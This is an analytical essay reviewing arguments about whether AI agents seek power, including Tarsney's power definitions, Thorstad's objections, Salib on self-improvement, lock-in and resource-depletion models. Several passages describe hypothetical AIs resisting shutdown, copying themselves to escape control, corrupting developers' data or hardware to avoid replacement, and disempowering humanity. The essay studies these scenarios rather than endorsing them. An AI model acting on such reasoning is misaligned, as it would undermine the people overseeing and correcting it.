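| Inclusion: it offers all the other branch's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority: it extends the other branch's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion: inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority: interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

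As an example of inclusion, suppose one branch lets the agent choose between outcomes a and b, while the other also offers c. A third of agents like c best and take the wider branch. The rest have no reason to prefer either branch and, on Tarsney's assumption, choose at random. Two thirds of all agents therefore take the wider branch.

Interiority is closer to having more of an all-purpose resource, such as money or computing power. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, and an upgrade would let it give any one of them 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Every agent with a preference between the outcomes wants this upgrade, but some want it much more than others. For an agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, the upgrade would raise expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so the agent would accept up to a 37.5 per cent risk of its worst outcome for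 a chance at the upgrade. For an agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, expected utility would rise from 0.75 to 0.9, and the agent would accept a risk of only up to about 17 per cent.

Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, since almost every choice closes off something. Relabelling makes more comparisons possible by ignoring which outcomes the agent can bring about, but a branch with more power in this sense can be no more likely to be chosen. Suppose the first branch gives outcomes x, y and z probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while the second lets the agent choose between lotteries with probabilities of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels x and y turns the first branch's lottery into one of the second's, so the second branch has more power under permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer x to y take the first branch, and agents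 that prefer y to x, which are equally likely, take the second. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it benefits only agents that would have taken the second branch anyway.

Tarsney uses inclusion to defend self-preservation. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as much as death. This argument fails in Gallow's model, where surviving and doing nothing leads to a different world from dying. The agent may care about the difference, so neither option includes the other. The defence works best for agents that care about results but not how they come about.

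### Two options that power cannot rank

None of Tarsney's four definitions can compare every pair of options. He proves that no other definition can either, if it is to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof holds whenever there are more than two outcomes.

One option lets the agent remove any one of the four outcomes, after which the remaining three each have probability 1/3. The other lets it raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the other three. The better option depends on how many outcomes the agent likes:

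| Utilities of the four outcomes | Expected utility from removing one | Expected utility from raising one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes three of the four outcomes wants to be able to rule out the fourth, while an agent that likes only one wants to make that one more likely. Tarsney's assumptions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are of the first kind and another in which nearly all are of the second. A forecaster who doesn't know which distribution applies therefore can't say which option an agent is more likely to choose.

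Measuring power with a number doesn't help. Tarsney considers averaging, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give to that set. Both options score about 0.65. Both score 0.6 if the measure is instead the best expected utility averaged over independent uniform utilities, much as Turner and colleagues do. The two options are equally powerful by either measure, yet nearly everyone in an easily pleased population would choose to remove an outcome.

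With independent uniform utilities, the agent is also equally likely to choose either option. Raising an outcome is better when the highest and lowest utilities add up to more than the middle two, which happens exactly half the time. A forecaster therefore needs some information about what kinds of goals agents have to do better than chance here.

### Absolute power

This difficulty shrinks when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its best outcome whether it is easy or hard to please, so no agent prefers any other position.

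An agent may still do better not to gamble for absolute power. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and it can expect v if it doesn't try. An attempt with probability q of success is worthwhile only if q exceeds v. In the four-outcome example, the hard-to-please agent can get 1/2 by raising its favourite outcome, so it would gamble if its chance of success were better than even. The easily pleased agent can already get 1 by removing the outcome it dislikes, so it has nothing to gain. If v were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across possible agents, a tenth of them would gamble on a 10 per cent chance of success, and nine tenths would gamble on a 90 per cent chance.

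Tarsney thinks absolute power is very unlikely in practice, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, since a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility. He therefore expects the thesis to predict more about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict little about systems in a world of many powers, like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

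The agent's horizon affects which of these descriptions fits. In a decision tree, the value of the first choice depends on the opportunities at the end of each branch. An agent that expects near-absolute power to come within reach in thirty years therefore has reason to protect that opportunity today, even if its present rivals would defeat any immediate attempt to take power.

### From useful to catastrophic

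Thorstad argues that people who fear power-seeking AI need a much stronger claim than the one they usually defend. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

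An agent with several goals may refuse to seek power if that means sacrificing some of them, much as concern for other people, fairness and the law keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank. Goal Realization therefore doesn't establish Goal Pursuit.

Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power and agrees that absolute convergence would fail for them. But he suggests that a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect this dislike than a liking for power, so agents might still lean toward power on average. This reply is fair if the forecaster really is ignorant, but people who train an AI usually try to give it scruples and may know something about how well they have succeeded.

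Levinstein and Rushing also distinguish pursuing power from dominating people. They argue that an agent with a distant goal will usually want its plans to survive surprises, as a traveller might carry taxi money in case the bus breaks down. Someone who wants a sandwich and already has the ingredients needs no such protection. A longer horizon therefore gives an agent more reason to prepare, but how best to prepare depends on its goal and abilities. Money is little use to someone who wants to become a monk, and an AI without a physical presence might want humans around to trade with. Levinstein and Rushing still estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

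Some writers argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because they expect developers to deploy misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals people would not want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the harm.

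A long horizon can make the second kind of failure more likely. Suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as a single loss of 1,000 but would gain 1 extra unit of value a year from the power it took. With a yearly discount factor γ, those gains are worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. The AI leaves humanity alone at γ = 0.99, where the gains total 100, but disempowers it once γ exceeds 0.999 and they total more than 1,000. If the AI instead counts a loss for every year that people remain disempowered, the loss grows along with the gains, and greater patience no longer favours a takeover.

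Thorstad thinks that modern language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, are unlikely to misunderstand human values so badly. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is evidence that the model can recognise such reasons, but weak evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had the means and a long task to finish.

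### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad also makes three objections to the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown or keep options open, which is different from setting out to disempower humanity. The best reply is that an agent that wants to keep running has a reason to gain some control over whoever can switch it off. How much control it needs depends on how hard those people try to switch it off and whether it can escape their reach another way, such as by copying itself elsewhere. A model without other agents can't determine how much it needs.

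Thorstad's next objection is that a simple trick could remove the danger. Suppose a programmer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If a patient agent can settle in any of four states outside Dreamland or any of 96 inside it, the highest reward is inside in 96 per cent of the ways of shuffling the rewards. By the reasoning of the theorems, most agents should therefore go to Dreamland. Defenders could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but Thorstad thinks this reply abandons the method of counting states that the theorems depend on.

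That reply gives up simple counting, but the danger remains. If the agent's goal treats all 96 states alike, Dreamland counts as one option, just as shutdown did, while the world outside still offers several that differ in ways the agent may care about. Gallow's readers made the same point about similar worlds. A forecaster should count only differences that matter to the agent's goals, and so needs at least a rough idea of those goals.

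Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways of shuffling these numbers would make him prefer a crime. But nothing in his upbringing made those shuffles equally likely, so they don't show that he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal. He thinks that a superintelligent AI able to learn values from reasonably good but imperfect training could likewise come to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, however many harmful alternatives it had.

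Defenders of the theorems can reply that the shuffles represent what the forecaster doesn't know, not how the agent acquired its goals. People have much less experience of what AI training produces than of what human upbringing produces. Krakovna and Kramar's result for trained agents doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that every goal that fits the training is equally likely, the kind of assumption Thorstad disputes. One of Gallow's readers went further, arguing that the only non-arbitrary probabilities for goals are those that the actual training process produces.

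Tarsney thinks the exact probabilities are in one sense beside the point, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof that catastrophe is likely before taking precautions, but it doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near 50 per cent. Gallow's even odds don't show this either, because they apply to one plan against another. If Sia had a thousand equally likely plans, any plan that involved seizing power would have an even chance of beating any plan that didn't. Yet Sia would choose to seize power only 1 per cent of the time if ten of the plans involved it, and 90 per cent of the time if 900 did.

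## An agent whose goal is met, changed or handed on

Gallow and Tarsney ask what an agent with an unknown goal will do, but they treat the goal as fixed. Over a long existence, an agent may achieve its goal, give it up for another, or leave it to a successor. Any of these could end the agent's reason to gain more power.

### A cake and a million paperclips

The AI researcher David Lorell imagines wanting only to bake a chocolate cake. Someone with that single goal would lose nothing if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. They would have no more use for power, just as Russell's robot would have none once it had fetched the single cup of coffee it was sent for.

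In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the agent can never be quite sure it has finished. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Even after it has made and counted them, its sensors or memory could be faulty. It can reduce the remaining doubt a little by making spare clips, counting again, or building more computers to look for mistakes. Since nothing else matters to it, it would use any amount of other people's resources for even a tiny reduction. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) similarly describes an AI that is told to clean the dust from exactly one room and might use up a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work.

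The argument works only if acquiring the extra resources is almost free of risk. Suppose the AI puts its chance of success at 0.999, and a huge new computer would raise this to 0.99999, a gain of 0.00099. If there is also a 1 per cent risk that the project backfires, because alarmed neighbours break into the warehouse and destroy the clips, the AI's overall chance of success would fall to about 0.990. The risk lowers the chance of success by about ten times as much as the computer raises it, so the AI should build the computer only if the risk is below about 0.1 per cent.

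An agent that is already likely to succeed has little to gain, as with Tarsney's gamble for absolute power, so it should accept little risk and would need better odds before attempting a takeover.

This caution depends on the agent having something to lose. If the goal is only that a million clips have been made at some time, nobody can undo a success. The neighbours could melt every clip and destroy the AI, and its chance of having succeeded would still be 0.999. A failed attempt to get more resources wouldn't lower that chance, so Bostrom's conclusion stands. If the clips must still exist next year, the neighbours could make the AI fail by destroying them, but then the goal isn't finished and the AI has a reason to guard them.

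A small penalty for effort would stop the AI more reliably. Suppose success is worth 1, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt but carries a penalty of 0.00001. Starting from a doubt of 0.001, the first recount gains 0.0009 and the second 0.00009. The third would gain only 0.000009, less than the penalty, so the AI stops. This is a clear case of lapse, since further recounts are still available and no harder than before. But the penalty would have to apply to everything the AI might do to reduce its doubt, or it could build a second machine to do the counting.

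### Giving up a goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected agents to protect their goals from change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. The paper distinguishes means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold for agents with almost any final goal, however strange.

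In one example from Southan and his coauthors, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press it. She paints as planned on the first day. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she isn't neglecting a goal by leaving it unfinished. Southan and his coauthors conclude that Marian never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time. They call this the timing problem.

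Readers of an online post about the paper objected that Marian acts irrationally on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows she will get one only if she keeps that goal. Someone who wants to run a marathon on Sunday and burns their only running shoes on Friday is likewise irrational on Friday, whatever they want by Sunday.

The paper accepts that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of a necessary means, but makes an exception when that means is keeping the goal itself. Someone without shoes on Sunday may still want to run, and so fails at a goal they have. Marian won't fail in this way, because by the time the wall is left unpainted, she will no longer want it painted. One critic replied that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, which an agent can neglect long before it fails at any goal.

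Which side is right seems to depend on what kind of desire Marian has. Some desires matter to a person only while they last. Someone who wants lunch because they are hungry loses nothing if the hunger goes away. Other desires are about how things turn out whether or not the person still cares, as when a parent wants their children to be safe after the parent's death. If Marian wants the wall to be blue in this second way, her later indifference would not satisfy her present desire, and the exception looks hard to defend.

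### Judging the future by today's goal

Several readers put the same objection in terms of how an agent scores its plans. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can make 10 at each of five steps. At the first step, it can also switch its goal to baking cakes and still make 10 paperclips. After the switch, it would bake 12 cakes at each of the four remaining steps.

| How the agent scores its plans | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
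|---|---|---|
| Clips at the present step only | 10 | 10 |
| Clips at all five steps | 50 | 10 |
| Whatever it wants at each step | 50 | 58 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer either plan. An agent that judges all five steps by its present goal keeps that goal. An agent that scores each step by the goal it will have then switches goals, and would do better still to choose a goal so easy that it could hardly fail. The readers thought that *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* must assume the first or third kind of agent, since most people who write about AI risk imagine the second.

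Southan denied this. In his view, an agent can use its present goal to look ahead and still notice that it won't have that goal later, so it won't be failing at a goal of its own. One example in the discussion is Ronya, who wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up this goal on Monday night and refuses cake on Tuesday. The refusal is a failure by the goal she had on Monday, but Southan doesn't count it as one because she no longer has that goal on Tuesday.

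Southan's way of counting works better for Ronya than for the paperclip maker. One reader restated Ronya's goal as having as few refusals as possible, and she has none either way. An agent that wants as many clips as possible gives up 40 of them by switching, even if it never experiences this as a failure. Southan replied that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, and that he claimed only that it leaves nothing dissatisfied.

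Other objections concerned what it means to have a goal. If someone tells their boss that their goal is to finish a report but doesn't care whether they still want to finish it tomorrow, the boss may doubt that they have the goal. On this view, having a goal includes some disposition to keep it. Gandhi, for example, would have refused a pill that made him want to kill, because he opposed murder. Southan prefers the usual, broader definition of a final goal, which doesn't require this disposition, because nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like and so one shouldn't assume that it would care about things as people do. He also told a critic that the nature of having a goal was the right place to look for a weakness in the argument.

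One reader argued that developers will probably build AI systems that want to keep their own preferences, because humans do and current AI systems seem to somewhat as well. Southan found this plausible, but replied that the paper addresses only whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, and that an agent may have other reasons to keep them. But such an argument needs assumptions about how people build AI, so it can't support a prediction about every intelligent agent, which is what Omohundro and Bostrom wanted.

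The paper concludes that an agent that abandons its goal need not be irrational. It doesn't follow that agents will abandon their goals, or even that they are as likely to abandon them as to keep them. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and Gallow finds a bias toward keeping desires even when they are random.

If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, most new goals will give an agent much the same reasons to seek power as its old goal did. An agent that switches from making paperclips to baking cakes needs less steel and more flour, but money, electricity and computers are as useful as before. The agent loses these reasons only if its new goal is modest or easy to finish.

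The prospect of change can still affect an agent that judges the future by its present goal. Suppose its goal has a 1 per cent chance of changing each year. Power that takes a century to build then has only a 37 per cent chance of serving the agent's original goal. This works like a discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.999 a year normally values a reward of 1 a year for ever at 1,000, but a 1 per cent yearly chance of change reduces this to about 91. The agent can respond by spending its power sooner or by using some of it to protect the goal.

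### Successors that want something else

An agent that wants to grow may have to build a more capable successor, copy itself, or alter its own workings, and something else then ends up with the power. Salib argues that an AI able to do this would often choose not to, because a more capable system with different goals could take its resources or destroy it. People fear advanced AI for the same reason.

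Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel. The new system begins to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on, and resists when the creator tries to stop it. Giving the successor the same goal may not help, because if each AI wants to make the paperclips itself, the creator has built a stronger competitor. He thinks such self-centred goals are likely, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself.

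The two AIs could instead share a single reward signal for all paperclips, but Salib thinks they might still learn different goals from it. Suppose the older AI earned its rewards by bending wire into clips and came to value the bending itself, while its successor found that casting clips in moulds was faster and came to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the older AI would see it as wasting metal. Salib cites an experiment that shows how this can happen. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

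An AI that alters itself faces the same danger. In a shorter version of the argument, Salib points out that if the altered AI had new goals, it would try to keep them rather than change back. The original AI might try to stop altering itself just before its goals shifted, but it would have to understand its own workings well enough to predict the shift.

Salib then asks in what order an AI is likely to gain three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning an improved version, which here means making sure it shares the original's goals. There are six possible orders:

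| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects the AI to do |
|---|---|
| See the danger, then the other two in either order | Wait until it can both improve and align |
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improve for a while, then pause until it can align |
| Improve, align, see the danger | Improve without pausing |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improve as soon as it can |

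He thinks AIs will most likely become able to see the danger first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems. To see the danger, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Improving itself takes the same understanding plus great skill in AI research. Alignment is harder still, he argues, because most ways of building a more capable system don't preserve the goals of whoever builds it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI systems are roughly as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way".

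### Is a successor worth the gamble?

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI, takes the opposite view. It holds that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. It also suggests that an AI might design a much more comprehensible kind of AI that could understand itself. If so, the pause Salib predicts could be short.

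Salib shows that building a successor is risky, but some agents should accept the risk. Suppose a successor that shares its creator's goal would make ten times as many paperclips as the creator could, while one that doesn't would leave the creator with none. A creator that wants as many clips as possible should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 10 per cent. A creator that only wants a million clips, and already has a 90 per cent chance of making them, should build it only if the chance of a shared goal is above 90 per cent. Salib's argument is much stronger for agents with modest goals than for those with unlimited ones.

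Suppose every generation faces the same choice, and each successor has a 90 per cent chance of sharing its creator's goal. The expected number of clips then rises ninefold with each generation, so building the next successor always looks worthwhile to an agent with an unlimited goal. Yet after 50 generations the chance that anything still wants paperclips is about 0.5 per cent. Almost all of the expected clips come from that one outcome in 200, in which production has grown enormously. In the other 199, the pursuit of power has defeated the original goal, though agents with other goals may have kept gaining power.

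Some kinds of growth avoid much of this risk. Critics of Salib point out that running faster on more processors is not much of an alignment problem, and that an AI might find better algorithms it could prove safe. Salib concedes that faster hardware is relatively safe, but replies that getting it could involve projects, such as building a chip factory, that people might notice and stop. He adds that even an identical mind might develop different priorities if it ran thousands of times faster. Exact copies of an AI start with the same goals, but they compete if those goals are self-centred, and large groups often behave in ways that none of their members want.

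It may also not be enough for most AIs to be cautious. If 99 out of 100 refuse to build successors and the hundredth doesn't care whether its goals survive, the most capable systems may descend from that one. Developers can also tell AIs to build successors, and have already begun to use AI systems to help build later ones. This doesn't yet refute Salib's argument, which concerns AIs that have goals of their own and some say in whether they build successors.

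Salib suggests that cautious AIs might stop people from building stronger systems by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. The AIs would also have a motive to avoid being replaced, since people tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. An AI that refuses to improve itself may therefore still seek power over anyone who could replace it. Self-improvement is only one way of gaining power, and the AI refuses it only until it can align a successor.

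### Goals that last for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) argues that goals could last for an extremely long time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. According to the paper, AGI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, correct any errors, and keep copies in many places. An institution built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or the action of intelligent beings would interrupt it.

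Storage is the easy part, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each copy of a goal independently has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged in any year, and the institution compares all the copies once a year and restores them to the majority version. Suppose also, to be cautious, that the goal is lost if most of the copies are damaged in the same year. A single copy has an even chance of lasting about 69 years, and three copies about 2,300 years. With 11 copies, the chance of losing the goal within a million years is about 0.04 per cent. With 21, the chance of losing it within a billion years is about 3 in 100 million.

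With any fixed amount of redundancy, errors will get through given enough time, as one reader of *AGI and Lock-in* objected. But here, adding ten copies extends the safe period more than a thousandfold. The assumption that copies fail independently matters more, since one catastrophe could destroy them all.

Preserving a description of a goal doesn't guarantee that anything will pursue it. If an AI kept its goals in a file separate from the rest of its mind, it could learn and improve while the file stayed the same. In today's neural networks, as Salib stresses, learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, and nobody can simply copy them into a different system. An institution could still store the whole network and restart the original whenever it wanted to check on a successor. The original would have to judge a system more capable than itself, the problem that made Salib's AI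 hesitate.

Salib's prediction is therefore compatible with the case for lock-in. He predicts a pause until an AI can reliably pass on its goals, and lock-in describes what could happen afterwards. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper on lasting effects, adds other routes to lock-in, including a global concentration of power, the first immortal beings, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. Its author is not very confident that such events will occur.

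If lock-in works, a goal need not drift or die with whoever first held it. A goal that can be completed, such as baking a cake, still ends when it is completed. But an institution trying to preserve its goal must also protect itself against intelligent beings who could interrupt it, so it has reason to hold power over them until the goal is achieved.

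## A sole owner who can use up or conserve its environment

An institution that has locked in its goal and defeated every rival has to decide what to do with the forests, oceans and cities it controls. Since nobody can fight back, its main danger is using up something it will need later. It might leave a place alone because it has no interest in it, or look after it because the place is more useful intact.

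### Taking from places the agent doesn't care about

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave people alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model for checking such arguments.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state at every step. The agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state together determine its next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and an action can use resources up, return them or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter and technology that lets the agent turn some materials into others. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool.

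The agent assigns a number to every possible state of every region, and its utility is the sum of the numbers for the states the regions are in when it stops acting. Earlier states do not count, and there is no discounting. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives all the region's states the same number. It acts in such a region only to get resources to use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources in a region and replaces any it uses. Building solar panels is their example, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it borrows only resources that those plans leave idle.

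Suppose an agent wants to build as many monuments as possible in one region and is indifferent to a wooded hill in another. Each monument takes 10 units of steel, and the agent has 16, so it can build one and have 6 left over. If it opened a mine on the hill, it would use 4 of those units as machinery, recover them afterward, and gain 4 new ones. It would then have 10 units, enough for a second monument.

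Because the mine borrows only idle steel, adding it to a plan can't make the outcome worse for the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the hill. They then prove that every best plan does so if the extra resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. In this example, the second monument is that better result.

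This holds even if the agent cares a little about the hill. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of the hill can make to the agent's utility. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the hill if the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ. For example, if the agent can use those resources to build a monument worth 1, and the state of the hill matters by at most 0.5, it will use the hill.

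### When the agent leaves a region alone

An indifferent agent is certain to leave the hill alone only if every way of getting resources from it would consume something the agent could put to better use elsewhere. If the steel were merely useless, the agent would lose nothing by mining it and might do so anyway. An agent that cares about the hill will leave it alone if it values keeping the hill as it is more than what it could gain elsewhere from the hill's resources.

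An agent that cares about a region may also want to change it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this with a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of m bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and some regions may matter more to it than others.

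If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the other regions together contain at least m 0s, every best plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If the agent does care about the region, every best plan leaves at most one 0 there, because the agent turns the other 0s into 1s or burns them. In either case, people who lived in the region and wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would be unlikely to get it.

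The Bit Universe makes the agent look more destructive than the theorems require. A burnt bit never recovers, so the agent can get energy only by destroying something. In the general model, taking resources from a region could also mean catching some of its fish or buying goods from the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade as long as trade brought in more than force or other means.

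In the model, the agent can take the Earth's energy as well as the far larger amount elsewhere in space, which answers Tipler's argument. Tipler would have to show that collecting the Earth's resources would use up more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

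By these figures, burning all the living matter on a square metre of land releases only as much energy as the land receives from ten days of sunlight. A patient agent would therefore care much more about how it used the land over the following centuries than about this one-time gain. This could lead it to keep the forest if trees were the best use of the sunlight, but not if solar panels were better.

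### A stock that grows back

The general model allows a region to recover after the agent takes something from it, but the theorems don't depend on whether regions recover. Since only the final state counts, the agent has no reason to prefer an early harvest to a late one. If it had any use for the wood elsewhere, it could manage a forest carefully for a million steps and then cut down every tree just before it stopped. Predicting how much of the forest it would keep in the meantime requires a model in which both growth and delay matter.

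Economists developed such a model for fisheries. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) describes how it changed opinions about private ownership. In 1962 the economists Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a sole owner, however impatient, would never reduce a fish stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a rational sole owner might deliberately fish the stock to the brink of extinction.

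The same calculation applies to a forest. Suppose it contains x units of timber and grows by rx(1 − x/K) units a year, where r is the growth rate when trees are few and K is the most timber the land can support. Growth is slow when there are few trees to reproduce, slow again when they crowd one another, and fastest when x = K/2.

Let d be the yearly return that the owner requires from anything it keeps. If d is 2 per cent, leaving one more unit standing is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.02 units to every later year's harvest. The extra unit actually adds r(1 − 2x/K). If felling costs nothing and the price of timber never changes, the best stock is therefore the one at which

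r(1 − 2x/K) = d, or x = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

If the resource's intrinsic growth rate r is 10 per cent a year and its carrying capacity K is 1,000 units, an owner that requires a 2 per cent annual return keeps a stock of 400 units and harvests 24 a year.

| Required return d | Stock the owner keeps | Yearly harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 25 |
| 2% | 400 | 24 |
| 5% | 250 | 19 |
| 8% | 100 | 9 |
| 10% or more | 0 | 0 |

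Suppose the forest is full when the owner takes it over. At d = 2 per cent, the owner fells 600 units immediately and then 24 a year for ever. The yearly harvests are worth 24/0.02, or 1,200, today, so the total is 1,800, compared with 1,000 for felling everything immediately. At d = 12 per cent, the same yearly harvests are worth only 200 and the total is 800, so the owner does better to fell everything.

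Even a perfectly patient owner cuts down half of a full forest, because the remaining half grows faster than the whole did. Conserving a stock therefore doesn't mean leaving it intact. The model also gives the owner no reason to prefer a wild forest to a plantation that grows equally fast.

Harvesting costs usually give the owner a reason to conserve, because the last fish or trees are harder to find than the first. The owner may then keep the stock above half of K. This incentive is weak for fish that swim in dense shoals, since each fish may be almost as cheap to catch from a small stock as from a large one.

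Economists still disagree about how often extinction would pay. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues claimed, from data on real fisheries, that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch, and that there is no threat of extinction even at high discount rates. Clark and his colleagues disputed this, and Clark showed that in Grafton's model, whether extinction can pay depends on the sum of two exponents, which measure how strongly the catch responds to fishing effort and to the size of the stock. Extinction never pays if the sum is more than 1, but if it is 1 or less, extinction pays at some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. For one of the disputed fisheries, Grafton's estimates added up to exactly 1.

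The initial size of the stock can matter too. The formula assumes that the thousandth unit of timber in a year is worth as much to the owner as the first. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop this assumption and find that a high interest rate makes extinction the best choice only if the initial stock is small. For populations that die out once they fall below a minimum size, Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, shows that the best choice is to finish off a sufficiently small stock whatever the discount rate. Even a very patient owner may therefore have no reason to save a badly damaged environment that it inherits.

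### Why a patient owner might clear the forest

Even a patient owner may require a high return, for example because it has a better use for the land. Fraser, Roberts and Brock, in *The economics of species extinction*, credit this idea to the economist Timothy Swanson, who argued in 1994 that species die out because people treat them as inferior assets. A slow-growing species has to compete with everything else its owner could invest in, including other uses of its habitat.

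Suppose a patient owner, who requires a 2 per cent annual return, could earn 40 units a year from a solar farm on the same land. A forest of 400 units would be worth keeping only if it yielded 48 units a year, or 12 per cent of the stock: 8 as the return on the timber and 40 to replace the income from the solar farm. It yields only 24. Clearing the forest gives the owner 1,000 units of timber now and 40 a year from the solar farm, worth 3,000 in total, compared with 1,800 for keeping the forest.

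The solar farm would be the better use of the land even if it earned somewhat less than the forest. The forest yields 24 units a year, but the owner could earn 8 units a year by felling the last 400 units and investing the proceeds at 2 per cent. Any other use of the land that earns more than the remaining 16 units a year is therefore better than keeping the forest, and a larger or smaller forest would not raise this threshold.

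*But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the more familiar example of horses and cows. It points out that horses are no longer economically useful, and that the remaining ones are there because some people like having them. Farmers now keep large herds of cattle for meat and milk, but the post adds that the number of cows may fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow meat.

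The other reason is the risk of losing the stock. Suppose the same owner faces a 10 per cent chance each year that a rival will take the forest. Each unit left standing must now earn about 12 per cent a year, 2 per cent for the delay and about 10 per cent for the risk. The owner fells the whole forest, although it is as patient as before. This assumes that it can use the timber at once or store it safely, since felling early would not help if the rival could steal logs as easily as trees.

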